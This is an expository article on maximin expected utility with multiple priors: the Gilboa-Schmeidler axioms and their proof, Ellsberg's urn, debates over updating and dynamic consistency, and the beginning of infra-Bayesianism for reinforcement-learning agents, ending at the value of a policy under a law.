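# Maximin expected utility with multiple priors and its role in infra-Bayesianism

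## What the rule says and which axioms imply it

Maximin expected utility is a rule for choosing among options when the person choosing cannot settle on one probability distribution. The person considers a set of distributions, calculates each option's average utility under each distribution, and picks the option whose lowest average is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved which patterns of preference are equivalent to following the rule in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). Economists use the rule to model people who avoid bets with unknown odds, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, on the same idea.

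Some vocabulary is needed first. A state is one way the uncertain matter could turn out. An act is an option, described by what it yields in each state. Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome, and a prior is a probability distribution over the states that the person holds before the evidence comes in. Given a prior p, the expected utility of an act f is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

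E_p[u(f)] = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s))

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory in 1954. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates chooses as though they held a single prior and maximised expected utility under it. Decision theorists call this the Bayesian approach.

Sometimes the person has no good reason to pick one prior over another. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the same medical facts about a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got answers between 25% and 53%. Uncertainty that can't be described by a single probability is called ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

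### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gave the example that made ambiguity a problem for Savage's theory. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball at random. You choose between betting on red and betting on black. Then, with the same urn, you choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". The prize is the same for every bet. Winning it has a utility of 1, and winning nothing has a utility of 0.

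Most people whom Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, and also preferred black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. No single prior fits both choices. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black), but preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). The contradiction does not depend on how much the person likes money or risk, since every bet has the same two outcomes.

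These choices violate one of Savage's postulates, the sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same in some state, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. That payment is nothing in the first pair and the prize in the second, and changing it is enough to reverse the preference.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he put hypothetical bets to colleagues and reported no counts. He cared about whether people would stand by their answers after seeing that they conflicted with the postulates, and a number of them did, including Savage. Others, such as the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the postulates. A smaller group had the opposite preferences, for black over red and for red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow, which also fit no prior. Laboratory experiments in the 1960s and 1970s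 found that the common pattern was frequent and systematic.

A person who looks only at the worst outcome is indifferent among all four bets, because each can end with nothing. Minimising the greatest possible regret also gives indifference within each pair, as Ellsberg pointed out, so neither rule explains the pattern. Maximin expected utility instead applies caution to expected utilities, after the person has used whatever probabilities are available. In the urn, P(red) is known to be 1/3. P(black), written λ, can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so P(yellow) is 2/3 − λ. The results for the four bets are as follows.

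| Bet | Red pays | Black pays | Yellow pays | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | λ | 0, at λ = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − λ | 1/3, at λ = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Red beats black by 1/3 to 0, and black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow by 2/3 to 1/3, so the rule produces the common choices. The last column also shows why a single prior could not produce them. The bet on black does worst when the urn holds no black balls, while the bet on red or yellow does worst when it holds only red and black. The rule therefore evaluates each bet at its own worst case instead of applying one pessimistic belief about the urn to every bet. The rule cannot produce the rarer pattern as long as every prior in the set gives red exactly 1/3, because λ would have to be both above and below 1/3 for every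 prior.

Ellsberg thought that using the worst expectation alone was too severe, since it ignores the person's beliefs about which mixes are likelier. He proposed an index that gives weight ρ to the expected utility under a best-guess prior and weight 1 − ρ to the lowest expected utility. With equal chances for the three colours as the best guess and ρ = 1/4, the bets on red, black, red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow score 1/3, 1/12, 5/12 and 2/3, so the two choices stay the same but the margins are smaller. Maximising this index is equivalent to applying maximin expected utility to a smaller set of priors, in which every prior has moved a fraction ρ of the way towards the best guess. In this example, λ runs from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3, and the lowest expected utilities over that range equal Ellsberg's scores.

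### The six axioms

So far the set of priors has been an assumption. Gilboa and Schmeidler started from preferences alone and asked what conditions they must satisfy for such a set to exist. They used Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework, in which an act yields a lottery with known odds in each state. For example, the ball is drawn from the urn, and then a fair coin decides whether you get the prize. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so its value doesn't depend on the urn.

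Acts can be mixed because their outcomes are lotteries. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h yields the lottery of f with chance α and the lottery of h with chance 1 − α. The notation f ≽ g means that the person likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g means that the person strictly prefers f, and f ∼ g means that the person is indifferent. The axioms below are numbered as in the 1989 article.

- A.1, weak order. For all acts, f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons do not run in circles.
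- A.2, certainty-independence. Take any acts f and g, any constant act h and any α strictly between 0 and 1. The person strictly prefers the mixture αf + (1 − α)h to the mixture αg + (1 − α)h exactly when f ≻ g. Mixing both options with the same constant act leaves the preference as it was.
- A.3, continuity. If f ≻ g and g ≻ h, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h. No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
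- A.4, monotonicity. If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g. An act that is at least as good whatever happens is at least as good overall.
- A.5, uncertainty aversion. If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing two equally good acts never makes the person worse off.
- A.6, non-degeneracy. It is not the case that f ≽ g for all f and g. The person strictly prefers something to something else.

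All of these are standard except A.2 and A.5. In place of A.2, Anscombe and Aumann had the ordinary independence axiom, which is the same condition but lets h be any act. The urn shows why A.2 restricts h to constant acts. Red is preferred to black, but the preference reverses when each bet is mixed half-and-half with the bet on yellow. Mixing red with yellow is equivalent to a one-half chance of holding the red-or-yellow bet, and the mixture's lowest expected utility is 1/6. Mixing black with yellow is equivalent to a one-half chance of holding the black-or-yellow bet, and the lowest expected utility is 1/3. Ordinary independence forbids this reversal, so Ellsberg's pattern violates it.

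The order of the two bets doesn't change if each is mixed instead with a constant act, such as a coin flip for the prize, which ignores the urn and is worth 1/2. Half red and half coin flip is worth 5/12, and half black and half coin flip is worth 1/4, so the preference for red remains, as A.2 requires. A bet on yellow can hedge a bet on black because it is worth most under the priors that make black worth least (2/3 − λ against λ), whereas a constant act is worth the same under every prior and so cannot hedge anything. Gilboa and Marinacci liken mixing with a constant to changing the unit of measurement. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1986 working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offers a more psychological defence: people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, so they are less likely to reverse their preferences. This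 is a modest plausibility argument, and the objection that ordinary independence leaves no room for hedging is stronger.

A.5 is also about hedging. The bets on black and on yellow each have a lowest expected utility of 0, so the person is indifferent between them. A half-and-half mixture of the two gives a half chance of the prize if the ball is black or yellow and nothing if it is red. Its expected utility is ½λ + ½(2/3 − λ) = 1/3 for every λ, so it is as good as the bet on red. For a person with a single prior, by contrast, a mixture of two equally good acts is exactly as good as either.

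A person who may bet on either colour could try to make this hedge by tossing a coin to decide between black and yellow. Another version of Ellsberg's experiment used one urn of 50 red and 50 black balls and another of 100 in unknown proportion. He never let people choose both the urn and the colour, because a coin toss might then affect their choices. In the formal mixture, the lottery comes after the ball is drawn, state by state. The axioms above do not settle whether a coin tossed before the draw protects the person equally well.

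### The theorem and how the proof works

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved the following for acts that take finitely many values. A preference relation satisfies A.1 to A.5 if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of priors such that, for all acts f and g,

f ≽ g if and only if min_{P∈C} ∫ u(f) dP ≥ min_{P∈C} ∫ u(g) dP.

The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. With finitely many states, as in the urn, each integral is the sum E_P[u(f)]. (In general the priors need only be finitely additive, so probabilities add up over finitely many separate events but perhaps not over infinitely many.) A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every average of its members) and closed (it contains its boundary). A payoff's lower expectation is its smallest expected value over the set,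 so the rule maximises the lower expectation of utility.

The utility function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so only its zero and unit can be changed, as with a temperature scale. If A.6 also holds, C is unique among closed, convex sets. The restriction to convex sets matters because, in the urn, the two extreme priors, λ = 0 and λ = 2/3, give the same minima as the whole range between them, so no choice could reveal whether the person also entertains the priors in the middle. If A.6 fails, the person is indifferent among all acts, u is constant, and any set of priors would do. C contains a single prior, as in Savage's theory, exactly when the preferences satisfy ordinary independence. Gilboa and Marinacci add a sharper test, that C has one member if and only if f ∼ g always implies ½f + ½g ∼ g, meaning that hedging never helps.

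That the rule satisfies the axioms is easy to check. The work is in the other direction, from the axioms to the set C.

The proof begins with constant acts. Among these, A.2 is simply the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory for known odds, and their theorem supplies u. Any other act f lies between the best and the worst of the lotteries it can yield, so by continuity some constant act is exactly as good as f. The utility of that constant act becomes the value of f. By monotonicity this value depends only on the list of utilities that f gives in the various states, its utility profile. The result is a functional I, a rule that turns each profile into one number. For the urn, with utilities a_R, a_B and a_Y for the three colours, it is

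I(a) = (1/3)·a_R + (2/3)·min(a_B, a_Y).

The axioms give I its shape:

1. It is monotone, by A.4: raising the utility in some state never lowers the value.
2. It scales. By A.2, mixing an act with a constant act of utility 0 shrinks the profile and the value in the same proportion, so I(ka) = k·I(a) for positive k.
3. It commutes with adding constants, again by A.2: I(a + c) = I(a) + c, where c is the same in every state.
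4. It is superadditive: I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If a and b have equal value, this is A.5 together with scaling. If b is worth less than a, add a constant to b to make up the difference, apply the equal case, and take the constant away again.

A functional that scales and is superadditive is called superlinear. It is concave, so its graph lies below the planes that touch it. Each plane corresponds to a prior. To find one, pick a profile b with I(b) > 0. Let D₁ be the set of profiles a with I(a) > 1, and let D₂ be the smallest convex set containing every profile nowhere above 1 and every profile nowhere above b/I(b). By the properties just listed, I is at most 1 on D₂, so D₁ and D₂ do not overlap. Both sets are convex, so a separation theorem gives a linear functional that is at least 1 on D₁ and at most 1 on D₂. Its weights sum to 1 because the constant 1 lies in D₂ and at the edge of D₁,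 and a similar argument shows that none is negative. The functional is therefore the expectation under some probability distribution P_b. This expectation is at least I(a) for every profile a, and equals I(b) for b.

Let C be the smallest closed convex set containing the priors P_b obtained in this way for every such b. Then I(a) is the minimum expectation of a over C. Adding a constant extends this result to profiles with a value of 0 or less. In the urn example, only two planes are needed, and the touching prior assigns the full 2/3 to whichever of black and yellow pays less.

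Another separation argument shows that the credal set is unique. Suppose two different credal sets represented the same preferences. One of them would contain a prior that the other lacks, so by separation some act f would have a lower minimum expected utility over that set than over the other. But f is exactly as good as some constant act, which has the same expected utility under every prior. Both minima would have to equal that utility, which contradicts their being different.

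### Forerunners and the question of rationality

The rule is older than its axioms. Abraham Wald, in his statistical decision theory of 1950, recommended minimising the greatest expected loss when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. A year later, Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking the worst case over a restricted set of priors. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, studied tests between two approximately known hypotheses, each represented by a set of distributions. They showed that, for a broad class of such sets, the best worst-case test is an ordinary test between one fixed pair of distributions. The most closely related work is Schmeidler's own *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, published in 1989 but in circulation since 1982.

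Schmeidler replaced the prior with a capacity, a measure of belief that need not be additive. In the urn, black and yellow would each get 0 while "black or yellow" gets 2/3. Expected utility is then calculated with the Choquet integral instead of the usual average. If the capacity is convex, meaning that ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) for all events A and B, the Choquet integral equals the minimum expectation over all priors that give each event at least its capacity. Schmeidler's theory therefore coincides with maximin expected utility when the capacity is convex, as it is in the urn.

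The two models differ in other cases. A person might know of three states only that the second is at least twice as likely as the third, and Gilboa and Marinacci note that no capacity captures that set of priors. Schmeidler's axiom requires independence for all acts that rise and fall together across the states. This exempts obvious hedges, but such acts can still hedge each other in subtler ways. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of the utility profiles (0, 10, 20) and (4, 10, 14), with a set of priors running between (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) and (0.50, 0, 0.50). Each profile has a lower expectation of 9, but their half-half mixture has a lower expectation of 9.15. Schmeidler's condition rules out this gain, which certainty-independence permits. Schmeidler's model can also represent people who seek ambiguity, by using capacities that are not convex, whereas A.5 excludes such people. Both models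 remain in use. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) compares them and describes the maximin version as the more tractable.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy A.1 to A.5 chooses as though they ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors, whether or not they actually reason this way. The theorem does not by itself show that these preferences are rational. That would require an argument that a reasonable person may reject ordinary independence, and people still disagree about this.

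Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist who was himself drawn to Ellsberg's choices, argued against them in 1961. He compared two plans in which a fair coin decides which bet you get. Under the first, heads gives you the bet on red and tails the bet on black-or-yellow; under the second, heads gives you black and tails red-or-yellow. Someone with the common preferences prefers the first plan's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails. Yet the plans are the same, because each offers exactly half a chance of the prize whichever ball is drawn. Raiffa concluded that the original choices could not be sound. A follower of maximin expected utility values both plans at 1/2 and is indifferent, because the bets on black and red-or-yellow, worth 0 and 1/3 separately, hedge each other completely when a coin chooses between them. Ellsberg answered in his doctoral thesis that the coin had either changed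 the problem or failed to make Raiffa's preferred answer compelling. Raiffa's argument is only as strong as the independence axiom, which it needs to get from a preference for each part of the first plan to a preference for the whole plan.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that an account of rational belief should separate well-grounded assessments from arbitrary ones, and that a single prior looks the same in both cases. This is a fair complaint against Savage's theory, but a set of priors can be arbitrary too. The axioms guarantee that a set exists for anyone who satisfies them, but they don't determine which set a person ought to have when facing a particular urn or disease.

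## Choosing the set of priors and updating it

An obvious choice for C is the set of all priors that the evidence allows. The urn example used this set, with λ running from 0 to 2/3. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, however, the person's choices determine C. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) notes that this C need not match any set of probabilities the person was given.

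Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, separated the evidence from the priors behind the choices. In their model a person ranks pairs (P, f), where f is an act and P is the set of distributions that the information allows. Their axioms imply that the person applies maximin expected utility to a set φ(P) inside P. This can be the whole of P, which is the most cautious case, or a single distribution, which gives ordinary expected utility. Further axioms give φ(P) a simple form:

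φ(P) = (1 − ε)·{s(P)} + ε·P

Here s(P) is the Steiner point of P, a central point of the set, and ε, from 0 to 1, measures the person's aversion to imprecise information. This is Ellsberg's index with s(P) as the best guess. In the urn, ε = 3/4 again gives a range for λ of 1/12 to 7/12.

Shrinking the set can give different values to bets that are worth the same under the full set. Suppose one urn holds 100 balls that are black or white, and another holds 100 that are yellow, blue, green or red, both in unknown proportions. If every composition counts, a bet on black from the first urn and a bet on red from the second are both worth 0. With ε = 3/4, they are worth 1/8 and 1/16, because the central probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 are multiplied by 1 − ε = 1/4.

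A wider set of priors means more caution, because adding priors to C can lower the minimum expected utility of an uncertain act but cannot raise it, while a constant act keeps its value. For example, someone who uses the full range for λ would swap the bet on black for any positive chance of the prize at known odds, while someone who uses the range from 1/12 to 7/12 would want a chance of at least 1/12. Gajdos and colleagues proved that one person is more averse to imprecision than another exactly when the more averse person's set contains the other's, whatever their attitudes to risk.

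Even so, the set can overstate or understate how much the person doesn't know, for reasons Nehring (2009) gives in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. A person may have a definite probability for every event and still mark down every uncertain prospect. The theorem can represent that habit as a set of priors, which then overstates the ambiguity in the person's beliefs. The set can also understate the ambiguity. Suppose someone considers the full range for λ but scores each act by 7/8 of its lowest expected utility plus 1/8 of its highest. Every act then gets the same score as under maximin with the narrower range from 1/12 to 7/12, so choices between bets on this urn can't distinguish the two methods.

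### Pessimism and the rival rules

Critics have often objected that judging an option by its lowest expected utility is unreasonable. The objection is strongest when the set of priors, C, is wide. If C contains every distribution over 100 states, a bet that wins in 99 of them is worth no more than a bet that always loses.

Gilboa and colleagues traced this severity to an assumption they call caution. They began with the economist Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, which ranks f at least as high as g only if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in C. In the urn, this rule leaves red and black unranked, since λ could be above or below 1/3. They interpret unanimous rankings as those the person could persuade others to accept. The person still has to choose, so Gilboa and colleagues added a complete ranking and linked it to the unanimous one by two conditions. Consistency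 requires the complete ranking to preserve every unanimous ranking. Caution requires the person to like a constant act f at least as much as an uncertain act g whenever the unanimity rule does not rank g at least as high as f. Together with standard axioms for each ranking, these conditions imply that the complete ranking is maximin expected utility over the same set C.

The pessimism comes from Caution, under which one unfavorable prior is enough to reject the uncertain act. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is demanding. Someone who rejects it can keep the maximin formula and apply it to a smaller set of priors than the one used for the unanimous rankings. They add that what counts as hard evidence is subjective, much as a statistician's choice of significance level is. This is a fair answer to the objection that the rule is too pessimistic, but it leaves the size of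 the set partly to taste.

Other rules change the formula. Hurwicz weighting, used above to score the bets, gives some weight to the highest expected utility. The smooth ambiguity model puts probabilities on the priors themselves and averages a concave function of the expected utilities, so priors with low expected utility count for more, but no single prior determines the value. The variational model evaluates an act f by minimising E_P[u(f)] + c(P) over all distributions P, where the penalty c(P) keeps implausible distributions from determining the minimum. Maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that the variational model weakens certainty-independence, so a preference between two acts may change when both are mixed with a large share of a constant act, because little uncertainty is then left. Bewley's rule,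 used alone, leaves some options unranked.

### How new information reverses a plan

A harder problem appears when the person learns something before choosing. In an example with the same urn, a yellow ball pays 1 whatever the person does. If the ball is not yellow, the person learns this and then bets on red or black for a prize of 1.

Beforehand, planning to bet on black amounts to holding the black-or-yellow bet, which is worth 2/3. Planning to bet on red amounts to holding red-or-yellow, worth 1/3. So the person plans to bet on black. Now the news arrives that the ball is not yellow. The most natural way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately:

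P(red, given not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + λ)

P(black, given not yellow) = λ / (1/3 + λ)

As λ runs from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red is therefore worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0. The person switches to red because the news rules out the payment on yellow, which had hedged the bet on black.

Changing the updating formula would not fix this. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, compare the problem with one in which yellow pays 0 and the better plan is to bet on red, by 1/3 to 0. Once the person knows that the ball is not yellow, the urn, the news and the remaining bets are the same in both problems. Someone who considers only what can still happen must therefore strictly prefer the same colour in both or be indifferent in both. A strict preference for either colour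 overturns one of the original plans.

Dynamic consistency and consequentialism conflict here. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan that was best before the evidence came in. Consequentialism, in the sense used in this debate, means choosing after the evidence without regard to what a plan would have paid in states the evidence has ruled out. Siniscalchi observes in *Two out of three ain't bad* that if people value a plan only by what it pays in each state, the two principles together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle plus his way of updating. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so anyone who makes them has to give up dynamic consistency or consequentialism, at least in part. The alternative is to restrict the kinds of ambiguity the theory allows. The same choice arises for Hurwicz weighting, smooth ambiguity and variational preferences whenever they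 reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. Bewley's rule avoids the reversal, as Nehring points out, but only because it never ranks the two plans.

### Paying to avoid information

A person who fails to foresee the switch can end up with an option that is worse in every state. Suppose they can take the red-or-yellow bet outright or pay a small fee to enter the two-stage problem. Planning to bet on black looks worth 2/3, so they pay. They then switch to red, which leaves them with the red-or-yellow bet minus the fee. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an example of this kind, and Siniscalchi agrees that such naive behaviour is irrational.

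Someone who does foresee the switch has a reason to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. Choosing a colour beforehand secures the black-or-yellow bet, worth 2/3, while waiting leads to the red-or-yellow bet, worth 1/3. The person would therefore give up any amount of utility less than 1/3 to avoid the news.

In a starker example, someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads is an unknown p. The set C has one prior for each p from 0 to 1, and all of them give the fair coin a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. The person then learns whether the coins match. Under every prior, the chance of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 1/2, and the chance that both coins land heads is ½p. The probability that the fair coin landed heads, given a match, is therefore ½p divided by 1/2, which is p. If the coins do not match, it is 1 − p. In either case, the probability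 was 1/2 under every prior and now ranges from 0 to 1 across C. Decision theorists call this widening dilation.

The person now chooses between a payment of 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before hearing whether the coins match, the person values the bet at 0.5 and would take it. After either answer, the bet's lowest expected utility is 0, so the person takes the 0.4. Anticipating this, the person would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer. The wider range makes some sense, because once the coins are known to match, asking about the fair coin is the same as asking about the other one. But it is hard to accept that the person can predict, before hearing the answer, that either one will make the bet look worthless.

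### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection and Siniscalchi's reply

Al-Najjar and Weinstein concluded that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. Their test, taken from Gilboa and Schmeidler, is whether a person would regret a choice after someone explained its implications without adding new information. They argued that the single choice from the urn may pass this test, but that the person should be embarrassed by what follows from it over time. One such consequence is refusing free information. Another is letting money already spent affect a later bet. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the person first pays a fee S, which raises the payment on yellow to 1. Paying is worthwhile if S is below 1/3. After learning "not yellow", a dynamically consistent person who has paid a fee of 0.3 will bet on black, while one who has declined a fee of 0.4 will bet on red. Yet at that stage the two face the same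 decision, except that one has spent 0.3 and cannot recover it.

The published article, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), also offers an explanation for these choices. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may know more about the odds or be able to change them, so it is a good habit to be wary of unknown odds. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can rig the urn.

Siniscalchi replied that refusing the news does not show a dislike of information, because the person in the urn problem who declines to hear about yellow also gains the ability to commit to black. If people could commit to a plan, information would never hurt, since a plan can always ignore it. He changed the example to separate the two effects. Without information, the person must choose between red-or-yellow, worth 1/3, and black alone, worth 0. With information, the person can plan to bet on black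 if the ball is not yellow and still win if it is yellow. This plan is worth 2/3, so the information is valuable to someone who can commit. Someone who cannot commit will switch to red and get 1/3, the same as without the information, so the loss of commitment exactly cancels the gain.

He also thought the example of the fee misleading. Even with no fee, a dynamically consistent person bets on black when yellow pays 1 and on red when yellow pays nothing. The fee only determines which of these two problems the person faces. He is right, but the behavior is still odd, because the payment on yellow is as irrelevant as the fee once the person learns that the ball is not yellow.

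The deeper disagreement is about commitment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving is a fact about the body. But they argue that a set of priors is something a person made up in order to think clearly, and that a person who dislikes its consequences can revise it. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should give people all the time they need to reconsider and then take the preferences that remain as given. On that view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein are reporting their own taste for dynamic consistency. This reply is a persuasive defence of someone whose preferences have survived reflection, but it offers less to someone still deciding whether to adopt the rule, because the reversals are part of what that person has to weigh. Nehring adds that one could instead start from the premise that aversion to ambiguity is rational, and conclude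 that difficulties over time may be a real drawback of ambiguity that people have to get used to.

The explanation by habit is also open to doubt. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects, across countries and age groups, are misapplying a rule of thumb, and he cites experiments designed to control for this. But widespread agreement is weak evidence here, because people share many errors too.

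### Two ways to restore consistency

One repair changes the set of priors before the person learns anything, and the other changes which priors the person updates. In the problem where yellow pays 1, the lowest expected utilities are as follows.

| Method | Plan: red | Plan: black | Red after "not yellow" | Black after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, every prior updated | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
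| Rectangular set | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's updating | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed using rectangular sets of priors. A set is rectangular for a question the person expects to have answered if taking the probabilities of the answers from one prior, and the probabilities conditional on each answer from another, always gives a prior in the set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the set of priors for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular when the person will learn whether the ball is yellow. The prior with no black balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3. The prior with no yellow balls gives red a probability of 1/3 if the ball is not yellow. Combining them gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although everyone knows it is 1/3.

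Adding all such combinations produces a set in which P(red) runs from 1/9 to 1. The plan to bet on black, which loses only on red, is now worth 0, while the plan to bet on red is still worth 1/3. The person prefers red from the start and never reverses, but only because the set no longer fixes P(red) at 1/3, the one probability the person knew. This change also removes half of Ellsberg's pattern. Shrinking the set does not help, because any rectangular set that keeps P(red) at 1/3 contains just one prior. Any two different priors would combine into one that gives red some other probability.

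Rectangularity causes no such damage if the news is whether the ball is red, because every prior gives that the same probability. It also suits problems where each stage has its own ambiguity, such as daily draws from new urns, each filled by a different person. Siniscalchi reports that this approach has been the most popular in applications. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever news a person receives, and "not yellow" is ordinary news. *Dynamic consistency and rectangularity for the smooth ambiguity model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2025) studies the condition for one of the rival rules.

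Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the original set and the original plan, but apply Bayes' rule only to some of the priors, chosen according to the decision problem. When yellow pays 1, the person drops every prior with λ below 1/6. After "not yellow", the lowest probability of black is then 1/3, the same as for red, so the person has no reason to abandon the plan to bet on black. Dropping slightly more priors would break the tie in favour of black. When yellow pays 0, the plan is to bet on red, and the person can update every prior.

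This way of updating gives up consequentialism. The person hears the same news about the same urn in both problems but ends up with different beliefs, depending on a payment that is no longer possible. Siniscalchi, who defends ambiguity aversion in general, is uneasy about this. He considers an urn with 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow pays 1, the two plans tie at 2/3. For a person who has settled on black, the version of the updating rule that he examines then keeps only the prior that gives the three colours equal chances. After learning "not yellow", this person treats red and black as equally likely and perceives no ambiguity. If yellow pays 0, the same news leaves the whole range of priors in place. Yet ambiguity is supposed to reflect the quality of a person's information, which is the same in both cases.

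The method also gives less guidance than ordinary updating. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that the person must work out the best complete plan first, because the choice of priors depends on it, and updating then only produces beliefs under which that plan is still best. A Bayesian can wait and calculate only for the news that arrives, which saves a lot of work when there are many possibilities. Still, the method suits Ellsberg's urn better than the rectangular set does, since it preserves both the known probability of red and the choices the theory was meant to explain.

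Hill (2020) argues that no repair is needed because the standard definition of dynamic consistency is wrong and a better one removes the conflict. Kosoy and Appel accept the conflict and give up consequentialism, as Hanany and Klibanoff do, but Kosoy and Appel's update carries forward the payoffs the agent would have received had the evidence been different.

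## How infra-Bayesianism turns the rule into a learning agent

Kosoy and Appel, unlike the economists, needed sets of priors for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment it does not know at the start. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior over hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of an environment. The usual guarantees for such agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. If it is, and the prior gives it positive probability, the agent's predictions of its observations converge to the true probabilities.

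If the assumption fails, the predictions may never become useful. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb considers an agent that treats a sequence of flips as independent flips of one coin with an unknown bias. After s heads in n flips, it predicts heads with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, the prediction settles at 1/2, which is wrong but is the agent's best approximation. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction for heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

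Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, argued in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that realizability is bound to fail for an agent in the physical world. An agent has to calculate with its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other, more complicated agents, so no hypothesis the agent can use describes the world completely. Kosoy added in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that self-reference is also a problem, because an agent that heard a prediction of its own behaviour might do the opposite.

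A commenter on Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require computing the hypotheses. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group with no connections at all. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose the network can pick one in which every point is connected to every other, and the output reveals which function it is. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is practical to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right, though it is a judgement about what is practical and not a theorem.

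### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose that in an endless sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may follow no pattern that any computer could find. The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" is the credal set of all distributions that make this certain. Over this set, a bet that pays 1 if the tenth bit is 0 has lower expectation 1. A bet that the eleventh bit is 0 has lower expectation 0, as does a bet that it is 1, so the agent would prefer any positive sure payment to either.

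Kosoy, who used a similar example on AXRP, explained why averaging the distributions in the set would not achieve the same result. The average is a single distribution that assigns a definite probability to each odd-numbered bit. An agent that trusted those probabilities would accept any bet that looked slightly better than fair, and it could lose every one.

When the agent acts, what happens depends partly on its policy, the rule that gives its action after every possible history of actions and observations. A law Λ therefore assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. If U is the payoff of a whole history, the value of the policy under the law is its lower expectation:

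V_Λ(π) = min_{P∈Λ(π)} E_P[U]

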